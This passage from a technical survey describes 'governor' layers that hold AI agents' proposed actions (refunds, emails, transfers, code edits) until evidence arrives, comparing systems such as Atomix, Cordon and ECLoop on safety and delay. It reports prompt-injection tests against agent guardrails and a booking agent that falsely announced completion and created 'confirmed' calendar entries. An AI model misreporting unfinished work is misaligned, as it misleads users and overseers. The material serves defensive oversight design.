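# Governor architectures for AI agents: holding proposed actions until evidence arrives, and what the delay costs

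## What a governor does between a proposal and its effect

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a search, editing a file or sending a payment, and ordinary software carries them out. The model requests each action in text, and the software reads the request, performs the action and returns the result. A governor is a component outside the agent that decides whether and when a requested action takes effect. It lets harmless steps such as reading and searching pass, and controls payments, emails, deletions and other actions that are hard or impossible to undo.

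### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works. The software sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. If the model returns a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt as the agent's observation of what happened, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

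Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on its Claude models, gives the example of a request to fix some failing tests. On the first pass, the model runs the tests in a shell, and three fail. On the second it reads two files, on the third it edits one of them and runs the tests again, and on the fourth it reports success. All this happens, in the documentation's words, "without yielding control back to your code", and the file changes as soon as the software runs the edit. That is harmless for a source file with a backup, but a payment tool used in the same way would send money just as quickly.

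Tool calls take effect immediately by default, but developers can change this. The SDK accepts hooks, functions that run before a tool does and can block it. Anthropic's platform documentation advises developers to write the loop by hand when they need human approval or conditional execution. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) observes that most software for running agents keeps the default and treats a tool's effect as settled when the tool returns.

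### One refund, from request to payment

A customer writes to an online clothes shop's customer-service agent that her jacket arrived torn, that she has posted it back, and that she would like her $180. The model produces the words "process the refund". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same phrase to separate three events. The text is an output. It becomes a decision when a planning component adopts it as its next step. The action occurs when software calls a tool with credentials that can move money. Each of the three needs its own control.

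With a governor in place, the agent's tool call produces only a proposal, which is a record of an action the agent has requested but that has not yet taken effect. In *Agentao* (2026), a runtime for tool-using agents, this record has five fields: an identifier, the tool's name, the arguments, the capability the call involves, and metadata for permission checks and logs. The identifier stays the same, so every later log entry about the action can refer to the same request.

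The shop pays a refund once its warehouse has scanned the returned parcel, and on Monday there is no scan. The governor therefore places a hold, which delays the proposal without refusing it. The proposal goes into a buffer, which stores held actions with everything needed to carry them out or discard them. When the scan arrives on Thursday, the governor releases the refund, ending the hold and letting the action proceed. This is the moment of commitment, when a proposed action gets permission to take lasting effect. The payment tool then runs.

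| State | The refund at this point | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent has asked to pay $180; no money has moved | Release, hold or refusal |
| Held | The proposal sits in the buffer; the scan is missing | Release or discard |
| Released | The governor has let the payment go ahead | Payment, or a failure of the payment tool |
| Carried out | The money has left the shop | Only a later offsetting action, such as charging the customer again |
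| Discarded | The proposal is void; no money has moved | A fresh proposal |

"Released" and "carried out" are separate states because a machine can fail between them. If the server pays and then crashes before recording the payment, it may pay again when it restarts. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026) addresses this by having the system record the accepted action before performing the external effect, with a durable note of what it intended to do in place.

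Papers differ slightly on when an action is committed. *PROVISO* (2026) puts its "commitment point" after the model proposes an action and before the executor runs it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) counts an external effect as committed when it goes out to a service, a user or a network address. For the refund, these two moments are a fraction of a second apart, and the difference matters only if the crash happens between them.

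A governor works only if the agent has no way to act without it. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly recommends taking away the agent's tools for executing trades or dropping database tables. The agent keeps its read-only tools and gets one new tool for submitting proposals. Only the software that checks those proposals holds the credentials to carry them out.

### How a governor differs from a filter, a monitor and a prompt

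A filter also checks an action before it takes effect, but it can only allow or deny the action. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) specifies a filter called a Command Gate, a function that takes the type of action, its parameters and the context, and returns "allow" or "deny". The function is ordinary code and doesn't use a language model. If the code is correct and every call passes through it, no model output can cause a denied action to run, even if an attacker has manipulated the model.

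On Monday, though, both answers are bad. "Allow" pays for a jacket that may never come back, and "deny" turns away a customer who is probably honest. Chen and colleagues give the general reason. Write *H* for the history of events and π(*H*, *t*) for the part of it that a mechanism can observe by time *t*. If a history in which the action is wrong and a history in which it is right produce the same π(*H*, *t*), the mechanism cannot reliably tell which one it is in. The customer who posted the jacket and the customer who only claims to have posted it have left identical records on Monday. A cleverer rule would not help, and neither would a cleverer model, because the record that separates the two customers does not exist yet. By Thursday it does. For a proposed action *a*, the contrast is:

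- Filter: σ(*a*, π(*H*, *t*)) ∈ {allow, deny}, with one evaluation, at the time *t* of the proposal.
- Governor: *g*(*a*, π(*H*, *s*)) ∈ {release, hold, refuse}, with a new evaluation at later times *s* for as long as the answer is "hold".

*SafeCommit* (2026) uses the same three-way choice. It commits an action only if the action would be safe across a calibrated set of plausible states of the world. Otherwise it gathers evidence about the states in which the action would be unsafe, or returns a conservative fallback.

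By the same argument, a hold is useful only if some later observation would differ between the good case and the bad one. If the shop refunds torn jackets on the customer's word and doesn't ask for them back, no scan will arrive, so holding her refund only delays it.

In practice, the line between a filter and a governor is blurry. A denial works much like a hold if the agent proposes the same action again later, and some designs rely on this. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer that postpones a code edit, tells the agent which evidence is missing, and lets the agent decide what to do next. But the agent may not propose the action again. According to Anthropic, Claude typically responds to a denied tool call by trying a different approach or by reporting that it could not proceed. In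 the torn jacket case, a different approach might be to offer $180 of store credit, which the refund rule may not cover.

A monitor reports on actions after they happen. The shop could run a nightly list of refunds without a matching return, and the list would be accurate, but the money would already be gone. *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026) proposes an audit record with a field for whether an evaluation gated the action beforehand or only logged it afterwards. Monitors have the advantage that they delay nothing and work from what actually happened. Chen and colleagues describe the trade-off along the whole path from prompt to audit, where a later check has more evidence than an early one but may come too late to stop the damage. A monitor is often enough where the shop can easily reverse an effect.

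The easiest measure to add is a line in the agent's instructions telling it to refund only after the return has arrived. This probably prevents many bad proposals, but it cannot block one that the agent makes anyway. As the O'Reilly essay puts it, "Prompts are suggestions. Code is enforcement." Xu and colleagues similarly argue that an instruction can encourage a coding agent to investigate more but cannot verify that it did.

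*From Craft to Kernel* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the guardrails built into two agent frameworks, OpenClaw and NanoBot, against malicious instructions planted in material that the agent reads. The guardrails stopped fewer than 9% of unsafe operations. The models tested were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all long superseded, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a current agent would attempt an unsafe operation, but it does show how few of those attempts the guardrails caught.

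Chen and colleagues ran 45 workflows in which an unprotected agent always committed an effect that broke policy. In one example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and posts the summary to a chat channel. Each call looks fine alone, but the three together break policy. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 of the 45 before commitment. Cordon, which stages outgoing effects and examines the whole task before releasing them, stopped all 45. The team chose the workflows and built the rival checks, so the margin would probably be smaller in an independent test. The mechanism is still plausible, because the summary did not exist when the agent asked to read the logs, so a check at that point could not have examined it.

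### Where the idea comes from

The terms "commit" and "abort" come from databases, where a transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. Mohammadi and colleagues take their classes of effect from Gray (1978). They take the idea of offsetting a completed step with a later one from sagas, a scheme that Garcia-Molina and Salem published in 1987. Databases also had to deal early on with parties acting at the same time. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes the same problem with two agents that share a budget of $100,000 and can't see each other's plans. One is allowed to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000, so each purchase is within the rules, but together they overspend by $5,000. A component that receives both proposals before either takes effect can stop the second. A database can undo a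 change by restoring its own rows, but this does not carry over to agent actions such as sending an email, which no system can reverse.

Work on fault tolerance contributed the rule that a system should hold output until the state behind it is safely stored. A program that recovers from a crash by returning to a saved state can forget what it computed since, but it cannot retract what it has already shown or sent to someone. *The Computer System Trail* (Gupta, 2026) has a chapter on external synchrony, a file-system design descended from this rule, in which pending output triggers the write to disk. The wait there is usually short, and its end establishes only that the data will survive a crash. A governor needs evidence that the action is right, which may take days to arrive or may never come.

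Under the least-commitment principle from planning research, for which Xu and colleagues cite Weld (1994), a planner puts off a decision until the constraints require it. For example, it leaves the order of two errands open until something forces one to come first. The planner is still only making a plan, so the delay uses some computation, whereas a governor delays the action itself, which can keep a customer waiting.

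### A word without a standard definition

"Governor" is one of several names for this component, and it has no standard definition. Sterling uses "meta-agent", PROVISO "controller", Xu and colleagues "execution layer", and the O'Reilly essay "kernel". The word "governor" also covers different designs. Wen and colleagues call their principle "Kernel-as-Governor" and limit the model to generating proposals, but their sample code returns either BLOCK or ALLOW, which makes it a filter in the sense above. Their kernel also sends the reason for a block back to the agent so that it can correct course. Zagarella's "iteration governor" sets how strict the check should be, raising the level of assurance that an action needs after a failed check and lowering it slowly after a run of passes.

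Zagarella's text is an individual draft from August 2026 that expires in February 2027. It appears on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, but it is not a standard and has no formal standing in the IETF's process.

### Latency, throughput and usefulness

Holding actions has drawbacks even when every decision is correct. The most visible is that each action finishes later. For the jacket, the delay is three days, nearly all of it spent waiting for the parcel. Chen and colleagues report that tasks under Cordon took 24.6 to 27.9% less time on average than tasks with no protection, but this excludes time spent waiting for approval, which makes up most of the delay for a held action.

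Throughput is the number of actions that finish per hour, and it can stay level while latency rises. A shop that holds every refund for three days pays out as many per week as before, once the first three days have passed, provided the buffer has room and the agent moves on to other customers. Throughput falls when held actions have to wait for a scarce resource, usually a human reviewer. Suppose a clerk needs three minutes to check a refund and the agents propose 50 an hour. The clerk clears 20 an hour, so the backlog grows by 30 every hour and each refund waits longer than the last. According to the O'Reilly essay, reviewers in this position tend to stop reading and click "approve", which leaves the refunds delayed but no longer checked.

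The third drawback is lost usefulness, when sound tasks fail or people abandon them. It arises mainly from false holds, in which the governor holds or refuses a sound action. Wen and colleagues report that their system wrongly intercepted fewer than 6% of harmless operations in NanoBot, but they also describe benchmark tasks with up to 18 tool calls in a row. If 6% of calls were wrongly intercepted and the errors were independent, an 18-call task would have about a one in three chance (0.94<sup>18</sup>) of avoiding a false interception. This estimate is pessimistic because the true rate is below 6% and an agent can often recover from an interception. Where a violation ends the whole session, Wen and colleagues put the waste at 1,400 tokens or more per failed attempt (tokens are the fragments of text that models process and providers bill for).

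Safety proofs do not measure how much usefulness an agent loses to delay. Sterling's theorems, for instance, establish only that bad things do not happen, so a governor that held every refund forever would satisfy them. Whether good things eventually happen is left to separate work. But holding actions does not always make an agent less useful. In Xu and colleagues' tests, coding agents solved more tasks with fewer tokens when a layer postponed their unsupported edits.

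## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone, and buffering them

A governor can reduce delays by holding only the actions that can't be undone. An AI agent booking a holiday can reserve a hotel room immediately, because the hotel accepts cancellations, but it can't take back a confirmation email. Atomix, a research prototype that sits between an agent and its tools, sorts tool calls this way and runs or holds each one accordingly.

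### Atomix's effect classes

Mohammadi and colleagues classify an effect by whether a later action can offset it and whether the governor can delay it. The offsetting action, such as cancelling a booking, is called a compensation. An Atomix transaction ends in either a commit, which makes everything in it final, or an abort, in which Atomix undoes or discards what it can.

| Class | Examples | When the agent makes the call | On commit | On abort |
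|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Database writes, file edits | The tool runs and returns its real result | The effect stands | Atomix runs the compensation |
| Reversible at a cost | Refundable purchases | The tool runs and returns its real result | The effect stands | Atomix runs the compensation, but a fee may remain |
| Bufferable | Local file writes, data in memory | Atomix stores the call and replies "staged" | The tool runs | Atomix discards the call |
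| Irreversible | Emails, transfers, physical actions | Atomix holds the call and replies "queued" | The tool runs | Atomix discards the call |

Delaying a bufferable action, such as a local file write, is convenient because other agents never see a half-finished change, but for an irreversible action, such as an email, delay is the only protection available. Files appear in two rows of the table because the same edit can either run immediately with a saved copy or wait in a buffer. The developer makes that choice in the tool's adapter, a short piece of code (about 17 lines in Atomix) that specifies the action's class, the resources a call touches, and how to undo or release it.

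Reversible actions take effect before they are committed. The hotel has the reservation from the start, and the commit only means that Atomix will no longer cancel it. Before the commit, outsiders can already see the reservation and react to it. If the hotel turns away another guest because the room looks taken, cancelling later doesn't help that guest.

An optional further class covers calls to payment services that accept an idempotency key, a label that lets the server detect a repeated request and carry it out only once. Atomix runs these calls immediately. The key prevents a duplicate payment but doesn't reverse a mistaken one, so a shop worried about wrong refunds should put refund calls in the irreversible class.

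### Telling whether an action can be undone

Sorting depends on someone labelling each tool correctly, and definitions of "undo" differ. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) counts an action as reversible only if the software running the agent can restore the earlier state from a recent snapshot without outside help. A hotel reservation is not reversible in this sense, because the hotel has to process the cancellation. A governor using this definition would hold the reservation, whereas Atomix makes it at once.

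*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes, from "no effect" to "irreversible". An action counts as restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent has permission to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The last condition rules out a public post that the agent later deletes, since its readers may remember it.

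Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for offering tools to agents. The standard lets a tool's maker attach hints such as "read-only" or "destructive". For 118 of the 481 tools with comparable hints, the class implied by the hints differed from the one in their registry. The registry is not a reliable reference either. It was drafted with AI assistance, and when Sufi rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving AI suggestions in batches, the ratings matched the registry for 75 and were stricter for 67.

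A correct label can also become wrong later. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, simulated a colleague's later edit to another paragraph, and then restored the saved copy. In all four versions of the test, this removed both the agent's mistake and the colleague's work. A three-way merge, which compares both edits with the original, kept the colleague's paragraph. In another experiment, the documented way to undo a commit in Git, the version-control program, restored the files but lost the markers of an unfinished merge. So the longer a transaction stays open, the more later work its compensations might destroy.

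Many agent systems provide no way to undo an action. Only 27 of the 435 works coded for the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) expose any rollback mechanism.

Sorting may also do little to reduce interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs and found that their system would have requested approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Only 119 of the 770 runs that originally succeeded would have finished without a request. A simpler rule that only separates reads from writes would have produced 1,895 requests. The finer system held the harmful action for approval in all 29 recorded attacks, compared with 18 for the simpler rule, but all 11 additional catches came from treating web retrieval as a possible leak. This evidence suggests that detailed classes help a governor decide how to handle an action more than they reduce the number of actions it stops.

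### A holiday booking from open to commit

Mohammadi and colleagues illustrate Atomix with an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. The orchestrator, the ordinary software that runs the agent's loop, handles the booking in five steps.

1. **Open.** Atomix starts a transaction for the booking.
2. **Record.** Each call gets an epoch, a number that marks its place in the order of events. Suppose the flight gets 11, the hotel 12, the car 13 and the email 14. The three reservations run immediately and return real confirmations, while the email stays at the gate. Atomix also records each call's scopes, meaning the resources it read or might change.
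3. **Seal.** Once every call has returned or been cancelled, the orchestrator declares the list complete. If a tool later tries to add an effect, Atomix aborts the transaction.
4. **Check.** Atomix checks whether any earlier work on the same resources is still unfinished.
5. **Commit or abort.** On commit, the email goes out and the reservations become final. On abort, Atomix discards the email and cancels the reservations, undoing dependent steps first.

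The list of resources the agent has touched is sealed before the check because it could otherwise still grow. Without the seal, Atomix might clear four resources before the agent touched a fifth.

The check uses a frontier for each resource, which is a number that the orchestrator moves forward as work finishes. It may set the frontier of resource *r* to *e* only when every transaction on *r* numbered below *e* has committed or aborted. Write *R*(*T*) for the resources in the sealed transaction *T*, and *e*(*T*) for the highest epoch in it. Then *T* may commit only if

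frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every *r* ∈ *R*(*T*).

This condition means that no older transaction may still be in progress on anything the transaction read or changed. The booking has *e*(*T*) = 14. Suppose another agent is changing reservations at the same hotel in transaction 9, and the adapter treats that hotel's reservations as one resource. The hotel's frontier can't pass 9 until that transaction ends, so the email waits even though the flight and car are clear. The orchestrator then moves the frontier to 14, and the condition holds. If the other transaction changed something the booking had relied on, Atomix aborts the booking and retries it with the new facts.

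The rule depends on the orchestrator moving frontiers at the right time. When Mohammadi and colleagues made the orchestrator move frontiers too early, all 200 test transactions committed out of order, and when it never moved them, all 200 waited. An agent that hangs can also block transactions until the orchestrator stops waiting for it.

The rule also doesn't check whether the action is a good idea. An email with the wrong travel dates passes if it is in the right order. In a test of 22 transactions with invalid content, Atomix on its own committed all 22. It stopped all of them once the team added a pre-commit hook, a custom check that runs on the sealed transaction. For the refund that waits for a warehouse scan, the governor would look for the scan in this hook.

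An abort can also fail. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, point out that a compensation is a separate operation, with its own permissions and ways to fail. A request to cancel a hotel room might time out, leaving the agent unsure whether it still has the room. Atomix can't prevent this, but it labels each abort as clean or unresolved. When compensations failed at a 30% rate, these labels were right in all 600 trials. With the labelling switched off, the system wrongly reported 36 of 600 transactions as clean.

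### Wrong classes and badly drawn scopes

Atomix relies entirely on what the adapter specifies, so a wrong class disables the protection. If a developer marks an email as reversible, it is sent immediately and a later abort can't undo it. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately misclassified an email tool, it sent 300 of 500 emails that should not have gone out. In a separate test with a mixture of annotation errors, the leak rate was 17 in 200 from wrong classes and 35 in 200 from missing compensations. These rates depend on how the team built the trials and don't predict how often a real deployment would leak.

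If a scope is too wide, agents wait unnecessarily. For example, when the adapter records "all orders" but each agent changes only one, two agents working on different customers' orders wait for each other, though the orders still come out right. Scopes that are too narrow can let conflicting actions through. If cancelling an order and changing its delivery address count as separate resources, Atomix detects no conflict and allows both, and the shop ends up with a cancelled order that has a new address. Over-wide scopes caused no violations in 200 trials, and over-narrow ones caused 66.

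The same file or web page element can have several names, which makes this harder. When Mohammadi and colleagues compared scopes as plain text, they missed 12 of 28 conflicts. Atomix, which first converts names to a standard form, missed none.

Wider scopes reduce concurrency. With agents on entirely separate resources, Atomix completed 5.09 transactions per step of the test, against 1.00 for a single lock that lets one transaction run at a time. When all the agents used the same resource, Atomix completed only 1.66. A scope that covers everything would lose most of that advantage. Wide scopes and the irreversible class are still the better defaults for a developer who is unsure, because the resulting delays are easy to notice and fix. Waghmare and Sufi similarly treat any unlabeled tool as irreversible.

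### Telling the agent that an action is waiting

The agent's loop would stop if Atomix left the email call unanswered, so Atomix replies that the email is queued, and the agent carries on. That reply looks a lot like success, but the agent doesn't learn whether the transaction committed until it ends.

Suppose the agent then tells the traveller, "Your confirmation is in your inbox." The traveller finds nothing and asks again, so the agent prepares a second email. Or suppose the agent marks the booking as confirmed in the company's calendar, where staff will act on it. The gate holds only the email, so these later steps can cause problems unless they belong to the same transaction and are held or reversed with it.

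*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar case with no governor involved. An agent booking flights clicked through the pages without checking what they showed, then announced that the booking had gone through, although it was incomplete. The agent then created two real Google Calendar events with a reservation number and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the process was complete.

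Language models probably differ a good deal here. In *AsyncTool* (2026), weaker models often made a call before a pending result it depended on had arrived, while stronger ones recognised the dependency and worked on other tasks in the meantime. *Async-RBench* (2026) includes scenarios in which an agent gets partial results first and must not treat them as proof of completion. Neither benchmark involves a governor's "queued" reply, and the Atomix experiments don't measure how often models misread one.

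Clearer replies seem to help. *RECEIPT* (2026) examines commands that prompt for input, such as confirmation of a deletion. If no input is available, some skip the deletion but still exit with the code for success, so the agent treats the files as deleted. Reporting the actual state of the process to the agent cut false claims of success from 34 to 9 across five models, without changing the models. By analogy, a governor holding an email should tell the agent that it has not been sent, may never be sent, and should not be resubmitted.

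Wording can't help when the next step needs a result that doesn't exist yet. Atomix has already run the hotel reservation, so the agent can put the booking number in the email, but a held bank transfer has no receipt number. Atomix releases the transfer only after sealing the transaction, so any step that needs the receipt has to go into a later transaction. The design therefore best suits tasks whose irreversible steps come at the end.

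### Tests of recovery and of the email gate

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on the retail part of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from simulated shop customers. The agent used GPT-4.1 and had up to 30 steps per task. At random, the team made a tool call fail before the tool acted, made it fail after the tool acted but before it replied, or delivered the request twice. A task counted as a clean success only if the agent completed it and left no duplicates or partly undone changes.

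With 30% of calls failing, Atomix had a clean success rate of 57% (17 of 30 tasks). Checkpoint replay, which restores a saved state of the workflow and runs it again, was statistically tied with it at 53% (16 of 30). The two also tied in a larger test with 114 runs and a 10% fault rate. In the first test, the other six alternatives had clean success rates between 0 and 7%.

A 30% fault rate is extremely harsh, since a task with ten calls would finish without a fault less than 3% of the time (0.7<sup>10</sup>). The gap also depends on how the faults arrive. When they came in bursts, at about 12% of calls overall, an agent with no protection completed 60% of tasks cleanly, against 67% for Atomix. The team also built all the alternatives itself, as simplified versions in one test program. The large margin at 30% is therefore good evidence that retries need some way to clean up after failed attempts,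 but weaker evidence for Atomix's particular method.

The email test distinguishes Atomix from checkpoint replay. The team set up transactions that were bound to abort for one of five reasons, such as a failed tool or a timeout, and ran 100 trials for each reason. Every transaction included an email to a real mail receiver.

| Method | Emails sent despite an abort, of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
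| Try-confirm-cancel, wired for email | 0 |
| Lock with log and rollback, wired for email | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Compensation only | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |

All the methods also delivered the 500 valid emails in a matching control test, so Atomix didn't avoid leaks by blocking everything. Zero leaks in 500 is still consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 0.7%. Checkpoint replay failed because running a workflow again can send its email again, and compensation failed because it runs only after the email has been sent. The two other methods without leaks needed about 50 and 30 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

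An "invalid" email here is one whose transaction aborted. In each trial, Atomix had already received an instruction to abort, and the result shows that it then withholds the email. The trials don't test whether Atomix can detect an email that shouldn't go out.

### Bookkeeping cost and waiting cost

Buffering takes computer time for bookkeeping (recording calls and checking rules) and adds waiting time when an action is blocked until something else finishes.

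Atomix's bookkeeping adds negligible delay. Mohammadi and colleagues measured 7.7 microseconds per step, compared with 0.8 microseconds without protection, while a typical tool call takes between 50 milliseconds and 10 seconds. τ-bench tasks without injected faults took 163.9 seconds with Atomix and 171.2 seconds without it, but with ten tasks in each group, the difference is probably noise.

Waiting adds far more delay than bookkeeping. In a stress test, four agents competed over two orders. After reading an order and before changing it, each agent called a real model, GPT-4o-mini, to decide what to do. Runs under Atomix waited 635 milliseconds on average, as long as the bookkeeping for about 80,000 steps. Runs under a lock that let only one agent work at a time waited 1,651 milliseconds, because the other agents sat idle during each model call of roughly 700 milliseconds.

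The same paper repeatedly reports "zero wait" for Atomix, which seems to contradict the 635 milliseconds. The zero comes from synthetic tests that replace the model call with a short pause (50 milliseconds where the paper gives a length). In the synthetic version of the stress test, the wait was 0.1 milliseconds. Multiplying that by 14 gives only 1.4 milliseconds, so a longer pause can't explain the whole difference. The synthetic contention tests also count only blocked time, so a transaction that aborts on outdated facts and restarts adds work but no measured wait.

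Mohammadi and colleagues don't explain the gap, but another of their measurements suggests a likely cause. When all transactions touched the same resource, each met 0.60 waiting points on average under Atomix, against 1.00 under a global lock. Agents that need the same order do queue, and 635 milliseconds is close to the length of one model call, about how long an agent would wait for another's call to finish.

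"Zero wait" is more believable for agents that work on separate resources, since Atomix gives them nothing to wait for. A global lock makes even these agents queue, for an average of 45 milliseconds with four agents and 2,369 milliseconds with 64. For agents that compete for the same resources, 635 milliseconds is the better figure to plan with. These waits are all for other software to finish, so a three-day wait for a returned jacket would be added to them.

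### Checking a whole task as one unit

Atomix leaves the size of a transaction to the developer. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest one phase of an agent's work, larger than a single call and smaller than a long workflow. Cordon, the system that catches a leaked key by examining a task's combined effects, treats the whole delegated task as one transaction. It applies file changes to a shadow copy of the workspace, so the agent sees its own edits while everyone else sees the old files. Messages and other outward actions go into an outbox. When the task ends, Cordon checks where the data in each pending action came from and whether the agent had authority to use it, then releases or discards them all.

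Atomix makes the hotel reservation at once because the hotel allows cancellation, while Cordon's rule for outward actions would put it in the outbox. With Cordon, the hotel would receive no provisional booking, but the room might sell out while the request waits, and the agent would have no booking number to work with.

Chen and colleagues timed Cordon on their 45 risky workflows under different approval policies. These timings include the wait for approval, which some other figures leave out.

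| Policy | Mean time per task | Model calls in total | Approval requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 25.55 s | 162 | 0 |
| Approve everything | 31.35 s | 119 | 45 |
| Approve some, reject some | 31.12 s | 127 | 40 |
| Reject risky actions | 23.64 s | 125 | 36 |

Approving everything made tasks 22.7% slower, and rejecting risky actions made them 7.5% faster because many ended early. Excluding approvals, Cordon's own processing took 22 to 23% of the running time. This is a much larger overhead than Atomix's bookkeeping, partly because Cordon copies the workspace before running a command, so start-up slows as the workspace grows. A drop in model calls more than offset this overhead. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to validation cutting off long unsafe runs, but that can't be the full explanation, because the number of calls was lowest when the policy approved everything.

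The approvals in this experiment were also quick. Tasks under Cordon took roughly 19 seconds without them, so the one approval in each workflow took about 12 or 13 seconds. A person in a meeting would take far longer.

It is less clear how much Cordon slows down ordinary work, because all 45 timed workflows contained a violation. For harmless tasks, Chen and colleagues report only correctness, which stayed about the same: 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on τ-bench, and 100% for both on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Undoing local changes took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and agents could resume work afterwards in all 15 trials.

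*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) uses a smaller unit for a data-analysis agent. The unit is one cycle in which the agent explores the files, runs code and validates the result. The cycle then either commits or starts again, and failed attempts leave no trace in the workspace or the agent's memory. On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, the agent scored 74.6% with the Qwen3.5 model, while Anthropic's Claude Code scored 64.0% with the same model.

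The improvement took 22.8 coding steps per task instead of 9.4 and cost $0.10 instead of $0.08. With a different model, GLM-5.2, the cost rose from $0.12 to $0.61 for a gain of 3.2 points. Sun and colleagues didn't measure time, but more than twice as many steps would normally take longer.

One of the paper's comparisons isolates the benefit of discarding failed work. On the environmental tasks, leaving failed steps in the workspace and memory lowered the score from 90.0% to 78.3%, though it also used a quarter fewer tokens. So a buffer can make an agent more useful by clearing away its mistakes. These tasks only involve analysing files, though, and an agent can discard a bad analysis without affecting anyone else. The paper's definition of a transaction also covers external actions, but the experiments don't test them.

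Large units make human review harder in one respect. GitLab's *UX Proposal*, a long-term idea not on the software-development platform's near-term roadmap, would let an agent stage all its changes and show them to the user when the task is finished. The user would see real results instead of approving steps in the abstract. But if the user rejects a new issue and accepts a comment that links to it, the comment links to an issue that doesn't exist. The buffer therefore has to record which actions depend on each other, and rejecting one may mean discarding several.

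### Releasing actions to several outside services

A buffer can discard all of its held actions together, because none of them has happened yet, but it can't guarantee to release them together. If the holiday booking also included a bank transfer to a local guide, Atomix would hold both a transfer and an email, then release them one after the other on commit. If the first succeeded and the second kept failing, half of the transaction would have taken effect permanently.

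Better buffering doesn't ensure that both actions happen or neither does. For that, the bank and the mail server would each have to guarantee their part, then wait for a final signal before carrying it out. Some databases support such a protocol, but mail servers and most web services don't. Zhu and colleagues make the general point that a local transaction can't make an uncooperative remote service atomic (all-or-nothing). Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records what went out and what failed. Cordon can apply its local file changes as a single unit, but it has to track each outward action separately.

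The situation is worse when the second service doesn't respond. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tests agents with requests that time out but take effect later, in one setting after 40 seconds to 2 hours. If the governor checks the bank in the meantime, it finds no transfer and may send another. An idempotency key makes the repeat safe if the bank supports one. Otherwise, the agent can only report that the outcome is uncertain.

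Developers can at least choose which action goes first, and so which one might be completed without the other. If the transfer goes first and fails, the governor can cancel the email announcing it. If the transfer succeeds and the email fails, somebody can write to the guide by hand. Atomix releases held actions in the order the agent proposed them, so if the agent proposed the email first, it would go out before the transfer, which could still fail.

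## Stating the evidence that releases an action

Before a governor can hold a refund until the returned parcel arrives, a developer has to specify what counts as proof of arrival. The developer does this with an evidence condition, a checkable statement of what the records must show before the governor may release an action. A complete condition covers the action, its object, the required observation and the method of checking. For the torn jacket, these are a refund, order 4417, a warehouse scan of the parcel, and a search of the warehouse log for a scan with that order number.

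If the condition doesn't specify which order the item belongs to, a scan of another customer's coat could release the jacket refund. If it doesn't specify how to check, it amounts to "make sure the customer has sent the item back", which a person or a model has to interpret again for every refund.

### ECLoop's four-part conditions

ECLoop, the layer that Xu and colleagues built to postpone unsupported code edits by bug-fixing agents, writes its conditions in this form. Such an agent often reads one function, sees a plausible fix and makes it without looking at the other code that uses the function. Xu and colleagues call this premature commitment. ECLoop lets the agent read files, search and run diagnostic commands freely, and checks only edits and the final submission.

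Each condition is a tuple φ = ⟨*b*, *v*, *R*, sat⟩. The last column below applies this form to the refund, which ECLoop doesn't handle.

| Part | Meaning | In a bug repair | In a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* | The type of action that triggers the check | Editing code | Paying a refund |
| *v* | The object | The function `split_name` | Order 4417 |
| *R* | The events that the record must contain | The agent has displayed the code that calls the function | The warehouse has scanned the parcel |
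| sat | A test that returns 1 if the record contains *R* and 0 if not | Compare the displayed lines with the location of that code | Search the log for the order number |

At the start of a task, a language model reads the bug report and an outline of the code, then drafts conditions in general terms, such as "inspect the callers of the function to be edited" (callers are the code that uses a function). Ordinary software then grounds each condition by replacing the general description with actual functions and files. It finds these in the program's syntax tree, class hierarchy and call graph, a map of which functions use which.

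ECLoop drops any condition it can't ground. This prevents the model from imposing a requirement that ECLoop can't check, but each dropped condition weakens the check. Dropping conditions is a reasonable default for code edits, which an agent can easily revise. For payments, it would be safer to pass the case to a person when a required condition can't be grounded.

### Holding an edit until the agent has read the callers

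Suppose a guest-list program crashes on one-word names such as "Plato" because its function `split_name` expects a first name and a last name. ECLoop begins with two grounded conditions. The agent must reproduce the crash before editing and look at the existing tests before submitting. The condition about callers stays general because the function the agent will edit is not yet known.

1. The agent runs the program with "Plato", sees the crash and reads `split_name`. This satisfies the first condition.
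2. The agent proposes an edit that returns "Plato" on its own. ECLoop now knows the function, finds two callers in the call graph, `make_label` and `sort_guests`, and grounds the condition about them.
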